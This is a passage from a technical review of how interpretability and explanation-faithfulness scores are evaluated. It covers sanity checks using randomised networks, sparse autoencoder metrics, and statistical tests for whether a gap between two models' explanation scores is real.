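where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a nearly perfect result. A method that returned fresh random noise each time would therefore pass with one of the best possible scores. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, so the test probably favours them for the same reason.

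The other problem is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change higher up can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. If a neuron receives two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other, Binder and colleagues' theorem applies. When random weights give the larger activations a positive total, the probability that the smaller activations' total exceeds it is at most about 3%.

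Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. After one late layer of ResNet-34 was randomised, the 1,000 class logits still correlated with their earlier values, and the LRP maps barely changed. The test penalises this result, even though an explanation should barely change when the network's output barely changes. The paper recommends using the test only to check whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, and not to rank methods that pass.

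Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. This hurt gradient-based methods most, although the largest gap between methods in VGG-16 shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34. The other version drops the comparison between maps and measures how much more complex they become when all the weights are random:

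score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

In this version, guided backpropagation ranks above the plain gradient, the reverse of the original result. Random attributions generally rank lower than before, but in some settings they still score slightly higher than GradCAM or another real method.

Hedström and colleagues scored all three versions for reliability with their MetaQuantus software. The entropy version beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, often only slightly, and no version scored above 0.74 out of 1. They also found that every explanation method they tried changed at least somewhat when the weights changed. Whether guided backpropagation "fails" therefore depends on how much change the evaluator requires, the order of the layers and how the evaluator compares the maps.

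### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

These tests use random weights to judge explanation methods. The same control can also test whether a score distinguishes between networks. Most of the recent evidence on this concerns sparse autoencoders.

Researchers use SAEs because single neurons are often hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. If only a few features are active at once, it may be possible to recover them. An SAE approximates an activation vector x as

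x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. One part of the SAE, the encoder, computes the activities from x. The other part, the decoder, holds the directions. Training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping most activities at zero.

For example, the vector (3, 4) needs two active features if the SAE's directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the SAE also has the direction (0.6, 0.8), one feature with an activity of 5 is enough. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

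Two common scores measure how good the approximation is. Cosine similarity compares the directions of x and the SAE's reconstruction of it. Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. A high value on either shows that the SAE preserves the activations, but neither score depends on what the features mean.

Automated interpretability scores are supposed to capture what a feature means. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a description, such as "the word 'papers'". A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in a mix of passages. The mix includes passages where the feature is inactive, so an overly general description can lose points. In "detection", the model picks out the passages that activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some words in each passage are marked,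 and the model judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

### Random transformers with interpretable features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied these scores to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model, which differed in their weights or embeddings (the token vectors).

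| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise-input control | Trained | New random noise each time a token occurs |

The re-randomised weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. For each version, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the vectors that pass from layer to layer, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 features per SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test a description of each. Their main score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for fuzzing, the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher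 rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trained and random networks had overlapping results, while the noise-input control was close to chance. The cosine similarity and explained variance of the reconstructions were also broadly similar for trained and random networks, and often far lower for the control. The re-randomised networks resembled the trained network more than the step-0 network did, perhaps because their weights were on the same scale as the trained network's.

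Another standard score measures how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. This score can't be used to compare a trained network with a random one, because the random network predicts text very badly with or without the replacement.

Heap and colleagues also trained very small SAEs on the billion-parameter model, with twice as many features as dimensions and four active at a time. These SAEs were clearly worse than the full-sized ones at reconstructing the activations, but their interpretability scores were similar.

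The scores for trained and random networks were similar, but the experiment could have missed small gaps because each average rests on 100 features and only the smallest model has results from several random seeds. Mistakes by the Llama model would also narrow any gap. One feature in a random network responded to "Stark" in all three of its top examples, but Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. If Llama often misdescribes simple features like this one, the random networks may be more interpretable than their scores suggest.

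The paper's first version was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The version published in 2026 has a title about the metrics instead. In it, Heap and colleagues state that they don't claim SAEs learn no more from trained networks than from random ones, and the evidence doesn't support that claim.

### Where training does show

Some earlier studies did find a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Many of the random network's features responded to single tokens, and the rest were hard to interpret. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

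Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because a rare word usually has a specific meaning, so a feature that is seldom active will often match a concept. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. Their own results partly agree with the one-layer study, because random networks scored lower than trained ones among the small Pythia models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Large language models are unlikely to learn less than small ones, so the score probably becomes less sensitive to learning as models grow.

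A different measurement did separate the networks. For each feature, they calculated how its activity was spread over distinct tokens in the passages that activated it most:

entropy = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is token t's share of the activity. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2. In trained networks, the average rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, it was usually lower and didn't rise in this way.

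High entropy alone does not identify a trained network, because the noise-input control also had consistently high entropy. Its features responded to many tokens for no describable reason. The clearest difference comes from combining entropy with how well descriptions predict features' activity. In random networks, the more tokens a feature responded to, the worse its description predicted its activity. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. A researcher comparing two models could count these features instead of averaging the scores of all features.

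Gerasimov and colleagues found another difference in GPT-2. SAEs could get high detection scores on a random copy of the network, but their features did not reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. They suggest reporting how consistently features reappear alongside the detection score. This result is a little surprising for single-token features, possibly explained by GPT-2 having about 50,000 tokens while these SAEs had 16,384 features, so two SAEs could each cover a different selection of tokens.

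### Are the scores right about the wrong thing?

A random network is not an empty one. Suppose a few active features z, such as the identities of words, determine a vector x through a matrix D, so that x = Dz. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The same features z describe the new vector, and only their directions have changed. An SAE might therefore recover real structure from the text that the random layer preserved. Actual layers also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that similar structure can remain after them.

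The noise-input control supports this reading. Its weights are trained, but each word no longer has a consistent vector, and its interpretability score falls almost to chance. Scores stay high in the re-randomised networks, which keep a consistent vector for each word but have no trained weights outside the embeddings. This suggests that consistent word vectors matter more to the score than training does. The comparison is imperfect because noise is also a very unusual input for a trained network.

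The sample features also responded to particular strings regardless of their meaning. In a step-0 network, one feature responded to "trainers" whether the word meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In a re-randomised network, the feature for "Stark" responded to Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A description such as "the word 'trainers'" would be correct and would predict the feature's activity very well, so a high score would be accurate, but it would not show that the network had learned a concept.

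Random networks may also create some of this structure themselves. In the simulations, an SAE could represent inputs made from sparse features with few active features much more easily than it could Gaussian noise. The difference was much smaller after both passed through a random two-layer network, and the network's outputs were fairly sparse whatever the input. If this also happens in large transformers, an SAE could find features that reflect the architecture rather than the text. Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more.

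### Random directions in a trained network

One can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the SAE. This tests whether a score depends on the SAE having learned the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with three such restrictions:

- Frozen decoder: the feature directions are random and never change.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what activates each feature are random and never change, apart from a threshold.
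- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start out random and may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

They report that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Probing tests whether the single best feature can identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing tests whether changing the features for "Paris" can make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris.

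These figures take the best baseline for each score. The results for one type of SAE in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B are more mixed:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three scores. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Some of the other comparisons may also involve real differences that three seeds per SAE were too few to detect.

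The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on editing, is also much less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a direction at that limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction. That leaves a lot of room for learning, because two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95, the probing score fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Even the higher minimum allows a cosine of 0.31 with a learned direction.

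Another problem with the editing score is that an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE apparently failed to train at all, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of 0.5. Its editing score was still 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. In layer 19 of Gemma, even the trained SAEs scored only about 0.51, so the baselines come close to them mainly because neither does much better than no edit. In layer 12, which is more informative, the fully frozen decoder does much worse than the trained SAE.

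The probing result is stronger evidence for Korznikov and colleagues' argument. Among 73,728 features, a few will track sentiment by chance, so the best one will look useful even if its direction is random. The frozen decoder scored 0.692, and its margin over guessing was 87% of the trained SAE's. A good probing score from the single best feature is therefore weak evidence that the directions are right.

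They also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still had an explained variance of about 0.67. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well whether it finds nearly all of the features or almost none.

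Some scores pass this kind of test. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs for the image model CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores for how well features match human-labelled concepts were clearly lower in both controls. Two scores for whether each feature represents a single concept barely changed, and CKNNA, which compares the nearest neighbours of inputs in two representations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Human labels probably help because they provide a standard outside the network, although they cover only the concepts that someone thought to label.

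Random directions can also be enough to detect a real difference between two models. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measures the change that further training makes to the connections in graphs built from SAE features, relative to the differences between runs with different random seeds. The effect of supervised fine-tuning was 15.9 standard deviations from the seed average with a trained SAE, and 16.4 with 32,768 random directions in place of the SAE's. Neither set of directions detected a change after reinforcement learning. Because the random directions detected fine-tuning just as well, the SAE's result is not evidence that its features are meaningful.

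## How can one test whether a gap between two models is real?

Suppose one model's explanations have an average comprehensiveness of 0.25 and another's have 0.40. The gap is real in the statistical sense if it would also appear on other inputs. If the claim is about how the models were trained, the gap should also appear after retraining them.

### What varies, and what the null hypothesis is

At least four things can change the gap: the inputs, the random seeds used in training, the explanation method and the removal operator. The inputs and seeds are samples, since a researcher might score 500 of the texts the models could receive and one of the training runs that different seeds would produce. The researcher chooses the explanation method and the removal operator. Because the operator is not drawn at random, a confidence interval does not cover that choice, and the researcher has to repeat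 the comparison with another operator and report both results.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make the same division for circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, and find that new samples and new settings can each produce very different circuits. Some of this variation is not error, since Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) report in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that prompts with different wordings tend to activate different circuits in the same model. Averaging over wordings would then blend several mechanisms instead of giving a better estimate of one.

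The null hypothesis, the claim that a test tries to reject, is usually δ = 0 here, where δ is the difference between the two models' average scores. The average can be over inputs alone or over inputs and seeds. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a model artifact, which is one set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it. A company choosing between two downloaded models needs to know about the artifacts. A claim that a training technique improves explanations is about procedures, and one artifact from each procedure is not enough to support it.

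### Scoring both models on the same inputs

Some inputs give high scores on almost any model, so both models should explain the same ones. *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (2025), which compares chemistry models, describes a paired bootstrap that works equally well for explanation scores:

1. Subtract one model's score from the other's on each input.
2. Draw differences at random, with replacement, until there are as many as there are inputs, and average them.
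3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval for the gap.

If the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero, the gap is statistically significant. The low values of Krippendorff's alpha showed that the ranking of explanations can vary from input to input, but the average over many inputs can still be precise.

A permutation test instead starts from the null hypothesis that the two models do not differ, which means their scores on any input can be swapped. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses this test to compare two ways of prompting a model. It swaps the two conditions on a random half of the examples, and repeats this 10,000 times to see how large a gap chance would produce. With only five inputs, one can list all 32 combinations of swaps. If all five inputs favour model A,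 only 2 combinations give a gap at least as large in either direction, so the p-value is 0.06.

### Training the models again

More inputs cannot make up for having only one training run. Let σₛ be the standard deviation of a model's average score between seeds, and σₓ the standard deviation of scores between inputs. A score averaged over m seeds and n inputs then has a variance of roughly

σₛ²/m + σₓ²/n

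If σₛ is 0.1 and σₓ is 0.5, one seed and 200 inputs give a standard error of 0.11. Using 10,000 inputs reduces it only to 0.10, but using five seeds with the original 200 inputs reduces it to 0.06.

A model's score can easily vary more with the random seed used in training than with the sample of test data. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) trained text classifiers with 100 seeds each. On a sentiment task, XLNet's F1-score had a standard deviation above 0.2 across seeds, and resampling the test data produced only about a tenth of that spread. These scores measure the quality of predictions, not explanations.

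In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned a language model 200 times per task, changing only the seed, and kept the models whose accuracy did not differ significantly. They explained each prediction with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and correlated each model's explanation with the average of the others'. In the simplest task, ten-word sentences belonged to one class if they contained "John" and to the other if they contained "James", and the correlations were close to 1. When a random word replaced "James", so that nothing marked the second class, the correlations for that class fell to about 0.7.

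On real texts, explanations were more stable for sorting abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than for sorting French press articles into news and opinion. The first task probably depends more on individual words that indicate the class. An estimate of seed noise from one task or class may therefore not hold for another.

LRP always gives the same explanation for the same model, so this variation came from the models. Using data from four online courses, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) finds that feature importances vary far more across five seeds for the model than across five seeds for the explanation method. In the most extreme case, reported in *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), three seeds of one training configuration for a vision transformer led to three different patterns, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable.

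Faithfulness scores may vary less than the explanations do. If each copy works differently and each explanation is right about its own copy, the explanations will differ but the scores may not. There is less evidence on how much the scores vary. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) checked its score for written explanations across three seeds and found mostly low variance and a mostly stable ranking, with some outliers. Three seeds are too few to estimate how common such outliers are.

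Sellam and colleagues released 25 copies of BERT, trained from different seeds, along with a method called the Multi-Bootstrap. The method draws seeds with replacement, separately draws inputs with replacement, averages the scores for the drawn combinations, and repeats. To test the effect of pruning, one would prune every copy and always draw each copy together with its pruned version. Two different architectures have no such pairs, so one has to draw their seeds separately. The 25,000 scores from 25 seeds and 1,000 inputs are not independent, because scores from the same seed tend to rise or fall together.

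### Beating random explanations, with two operators

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test whether an explanation does better than random ones of the same size. They keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, alter the rest, and compute the share of the prediction that survives:

retention = [s(rationale kept) − s(blank)] / [s(x) − s(blank)]

The same test is run on 50 random sets of tokens, and the win rate is the percentage of those sets that the explanation beats. The two operators are deletion and "retrieval infill", which replaces each token with one from another text in the dataset, excluding a list of words that would give away the label.

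In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, against 0.50 for a blank text. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the other words gives 0.72, so retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, and the win rate is 92%. Infilling the other words instead of deleting them lowers the probability to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

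They applied this to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets, with attention and gradients as the explanations. Under deletion, win rates ranged from 29.5% to 97.2%. These are the win rates for attention on e-SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs:

| Model | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85.2% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.3% | 77.5% |
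| Mistral | 71.1% | 67.5% |
| LFM2 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| GPT-2 | 64.0% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek | 63.7% | 65.5% |

Llama 3.2 falls by 44 percentage points, from first place to last, when infill replaces deletion. It leads Qwen by 9 points with deletion and trails it by 35 with infill. With 500 texts per dataset, both gaps would probably be statistically significant, despite their opposite directions. Most of the other models barely change. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the operator moves attention across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

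The problem may be even larger than 44 points. In a smaller test with GPT-2 on film reviews, attention's win rate was 59.8% when words were deleted and 12.9% when they were replaced with a token for unknown words. Basu and Chakraborty reasonably excluded masking for these models because it produces degenerate outputs, but this choice affects the result.

The paper reports that 18 of 56 explanations did worse than random under deletion. Nine of those had win rates between 45% and 50%. The published 95% intervals for comparable results extend about 4 to 6 points either way, so it would be safer to describe those nine as "no better than random". Ties also count as losses. If a text has five words and the rationale is one word, one random set in five will be the same word and tie with it, so even a rationale chosen at random would have an average win rate of 40%.

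Rewording the prompt also changed the win rate of GPT-2's gradients on e-SNLI, from 14.7% to 68.6%. GPT-2 answered only 31% to 34% of those questions correctly, about chance level for three possible answers, so these explanations are of a model that could not do the task.

The main limit of ICE for comparing models is that it tests whether one model's explanations beat random ones, not whether two models differ. If one model has a significant win rate of 57% and another an insignificant 54%, the three-point gap may still be due to chance. Testing the gap requires pairing the two models' win rates text by text and bootstrapping the differences.

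### Settings that favour a result

Someone who wants a particular winner can make use of this sensitivity. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched 18 combinations of common settings for a removal test: three sizes of pixel group, three ways of replacing pixels, and attributions with or without normalization. For each explanation method, they looked for the combination that improved its score most relative to its rivals. These are the results on a set of chest X-rays, where lower is better:

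| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient size | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient size | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The search can make any method rank first in some cases, but on ImageNet the gradient ranked first whichever method the search tried to favour. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the area under the curve appears to grow with the number of removal steps.

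Wickstrøm and colleagues compared explanation methods, but anyone comparing models has the same freedom to choose settings. Suppose two models are equal, and each of 18 settings has an independent 2.5% chance of showing a significant lead for model A. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁸, or 37%. Results from different settings on the same inputs are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 2.5%.

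When rankings change with the settings, one remedy is to rank the methods under every setting and average the ranks. This takes much more computation than using one setting, and someone still has to decide which settings are acceptable. The ranks also depend on which methods are compared. Fixing the settings before seeing any scores takes less computation, but it does not show whether the result depends on those settings.

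### AXE: scoring without altering the inputs

Another way to deal with removal operators is not to use one. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes AXE, a score for explanations of models on tabular data, and bases it on three principles:

- Local contextualization: the score should not always favour the same explanation for every input.
- Model relativism: it should not always favour the same explanation for every model.
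- On-manifold evaluation: it should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data.

AXE measures whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

1. For one input, take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs.
2. Find the k inputs in the dataset that are closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from the model's outputs for these neighbours.
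4. Repeat for every input. The score is the share of correct predictions.

For example, suppose the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever x₁ is above zero. If an explanation of the model's output at (2, 2) names x₁, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right and all have output 1. If it names x₂, they come from the two upper clusters and about half have output 0, so predicting the model's output from them is little better than guessing.

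The paper tested AXE on models that based their decisions on race or gender but behaved differently on artificial inputs, which caused LIME or SHAP to name a harmless decoy feature instead. In all ten cases, AXE scored explanations that named the protected feature above those that named a decoy. PGI failed to do so in three cases and PGU in seven. However, the decoys were easy to reject because they scored only between 0.68 and 0.77, so none predicted the output nearly as well as the protected feature. A decoy that closely tracks race, such as a postcode, would be a harder test.

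According to the paper, uninformative features should score near 0.5 on AXE, but that holds only if the model gives both answers about equally often. If a model approves 90% of applicants, neighbours chosen on any feature will usually predict approval, and almost every explanation will score near 0.9. Testing whether an AXE gap between two models is real therefore also requires a random baseline for each model.

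### Does one ideal answer hide differences between models?

In the January 2026 follow-up, Rawal and colleagues argue that comparing explanations with one ideal answer hides differences between models that predict equally well. The argument is strongest for images, because a benchmark that treats the object's outline as the right answer favours the same explanation for every model, even when the models recognised the object from different pixels.

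Their own example, the two linear models with weights of (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3), is less convincing. Each model already has its own ideal answer, but comparing only signs and ranks discards the magnitudes and so hides the difference. A metric that measured distance would give the explanation (0.7, 0.3) an error of 0 for the first model and 0.2 for the second.

Benchmarks with planted answers can avoid the problem in the same way, by giving each model its own answer, as XAI-Units does for its hand-built networks. The test of AXE also relies on planted answers, because its altered models were known to use race or gender.

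AXE can also miss the kind of difference that Rawal and colleagues want metrics to reveal. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal for every input in a dataset, and one model uses only x₁ while another uses only x₂. The models make identical predictions, and AXE uses nothing else about them, so an explanation that identifies x₂ as the important feature gets the same score for both, although it is right only about the second. Comparing the explanation with a planted answer would separate them. If only behaviour on the data counts, the two models are equivalent in practice, but then a metric cannot be expected to distinguish models that make the same predictions by different means. Rawal and colleagues' narrower claim, that AXE distinguishes models whose predictions differ, is sound.

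### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B classify the same 200 texts, and the same method explains both. The limits and random averages are the same for every text to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Lowest and highest possible | 0.05 and 0.30 | 0.10 and 0.80 |
| Normalized score | 0.80 | 0.43 |
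| Average for random rankings | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Share of the way from random to best | 0.50 | 0.29 |

B's higher raw score means only that its output falls further when the top-ranked words are removed. Normalizing by the possible range, as is done for AOPC, reverses the order, with A at (0.25 − 0.05)/0.25 = 0.80 and B at (0.40 − 0.10)/0.70 = 0.43. One could then say that A's explanations are closer to the best possible ranking.

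Accounting for the random baseline reduces A's lead over B from 0.37 to 0.21. Random rankings of A already have a normalized score of 0.60, so A's explanations cover half of the remaining distance, (0.25 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.50. For B, the fraction is (0.40 − 0.24)/(0.80 − 0.24) = 0.29. If A's random average had been 0.25, its normalized score of 0.80 would have been no better than chance.

Dividing each score by its random baseline shows whether a model's explanations do better than random, but it is a poor way to compare two models. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses this method. For A and B, it gives 1.25 and 1.67, which puts B ahead again. But even a perfect explanation of A could only reach 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, which is lower than the score for B's mediocre explanations.

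The next step is to bootstrap the gap of 0.21 over inputs. If the per-text differences between the models have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.28. This would support the claim that the explanations of this copy of A are better than those of this copy of B on texts like these, with this method and operator. Someone choosing between the two copies could use that result.

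Now suppose a researcher trains each model with four more seeds:

| | Original | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The average gap is 0.05. A t-interval based on the spread between seeds runs from about −0.10 to 0.20, so there is no good evidence that A's design or training leads to better explanations. The original gap was real for those two copies, but it arose largely because one training run happened to turn out well. If the gap had stayed near 0.21 with an interval above zero, the claim could have extended to the training procedures.

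Finally, the researcher returns to the original copies and replaces words with others from the dataset instead of masking them, recomputing the limits and random baselines. Suppose A now scores 0.30 and B scores 0.38, and the interval for the gap runs from −0.15 to −0.01. B now leads, whereas A led under masking, so neither model's explanations are better in general. If both methods had favored the same model, the evidence for a real gap would have been stronger, although both methods could share a bias.

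All of these results also concern a single explanation method. Even if SHAP does better on A than on B, another method may do the reverse, so a claim that A is easier to explain would need to be tested with several methods.

### "No significant difference" and equality

The results from the five seeds do not show that A and B are equally well explained. The interval from −0.10 to 0.20 includes zero, but it also includes a gap almost as large as the original one. A study with two seeds would be even less likely to find a significant difference, but its failure to find one would not be better evidence of equality. Similarly, a rotation may exist even when Varshney's test against the cosine noise floor detects none.

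*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) applies a sensible rule to claims that two systems perform alike. It requires a non-significant test and also a confidence interval tight around zero. An equivalence test makes "tight" precise by reversing the null hypothesis. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice, such as 0.05. The null hypothesis is then that the true gap is at least that large in one direction or the other, and two one-sided tests try to reject each possibility:

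- The gap is −0.05 or lower.
- The gap is 0.05 or higher.

If both tests reject at the 5% level, the models are equivalent within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. In the invented example, that interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.17, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence. With the same spread between seeds, the researcher would need about 24 seeds per model to show equivalence, even if the observed gap were zero.

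A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With enough seeds and inputs, an interval from 0.005 to 0.015 would exclude zero and still lie well inside the margin. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, because a wide enough margin can make a large gap count as equivalence, as a margin of 0.2 would have done for the five-seed result.
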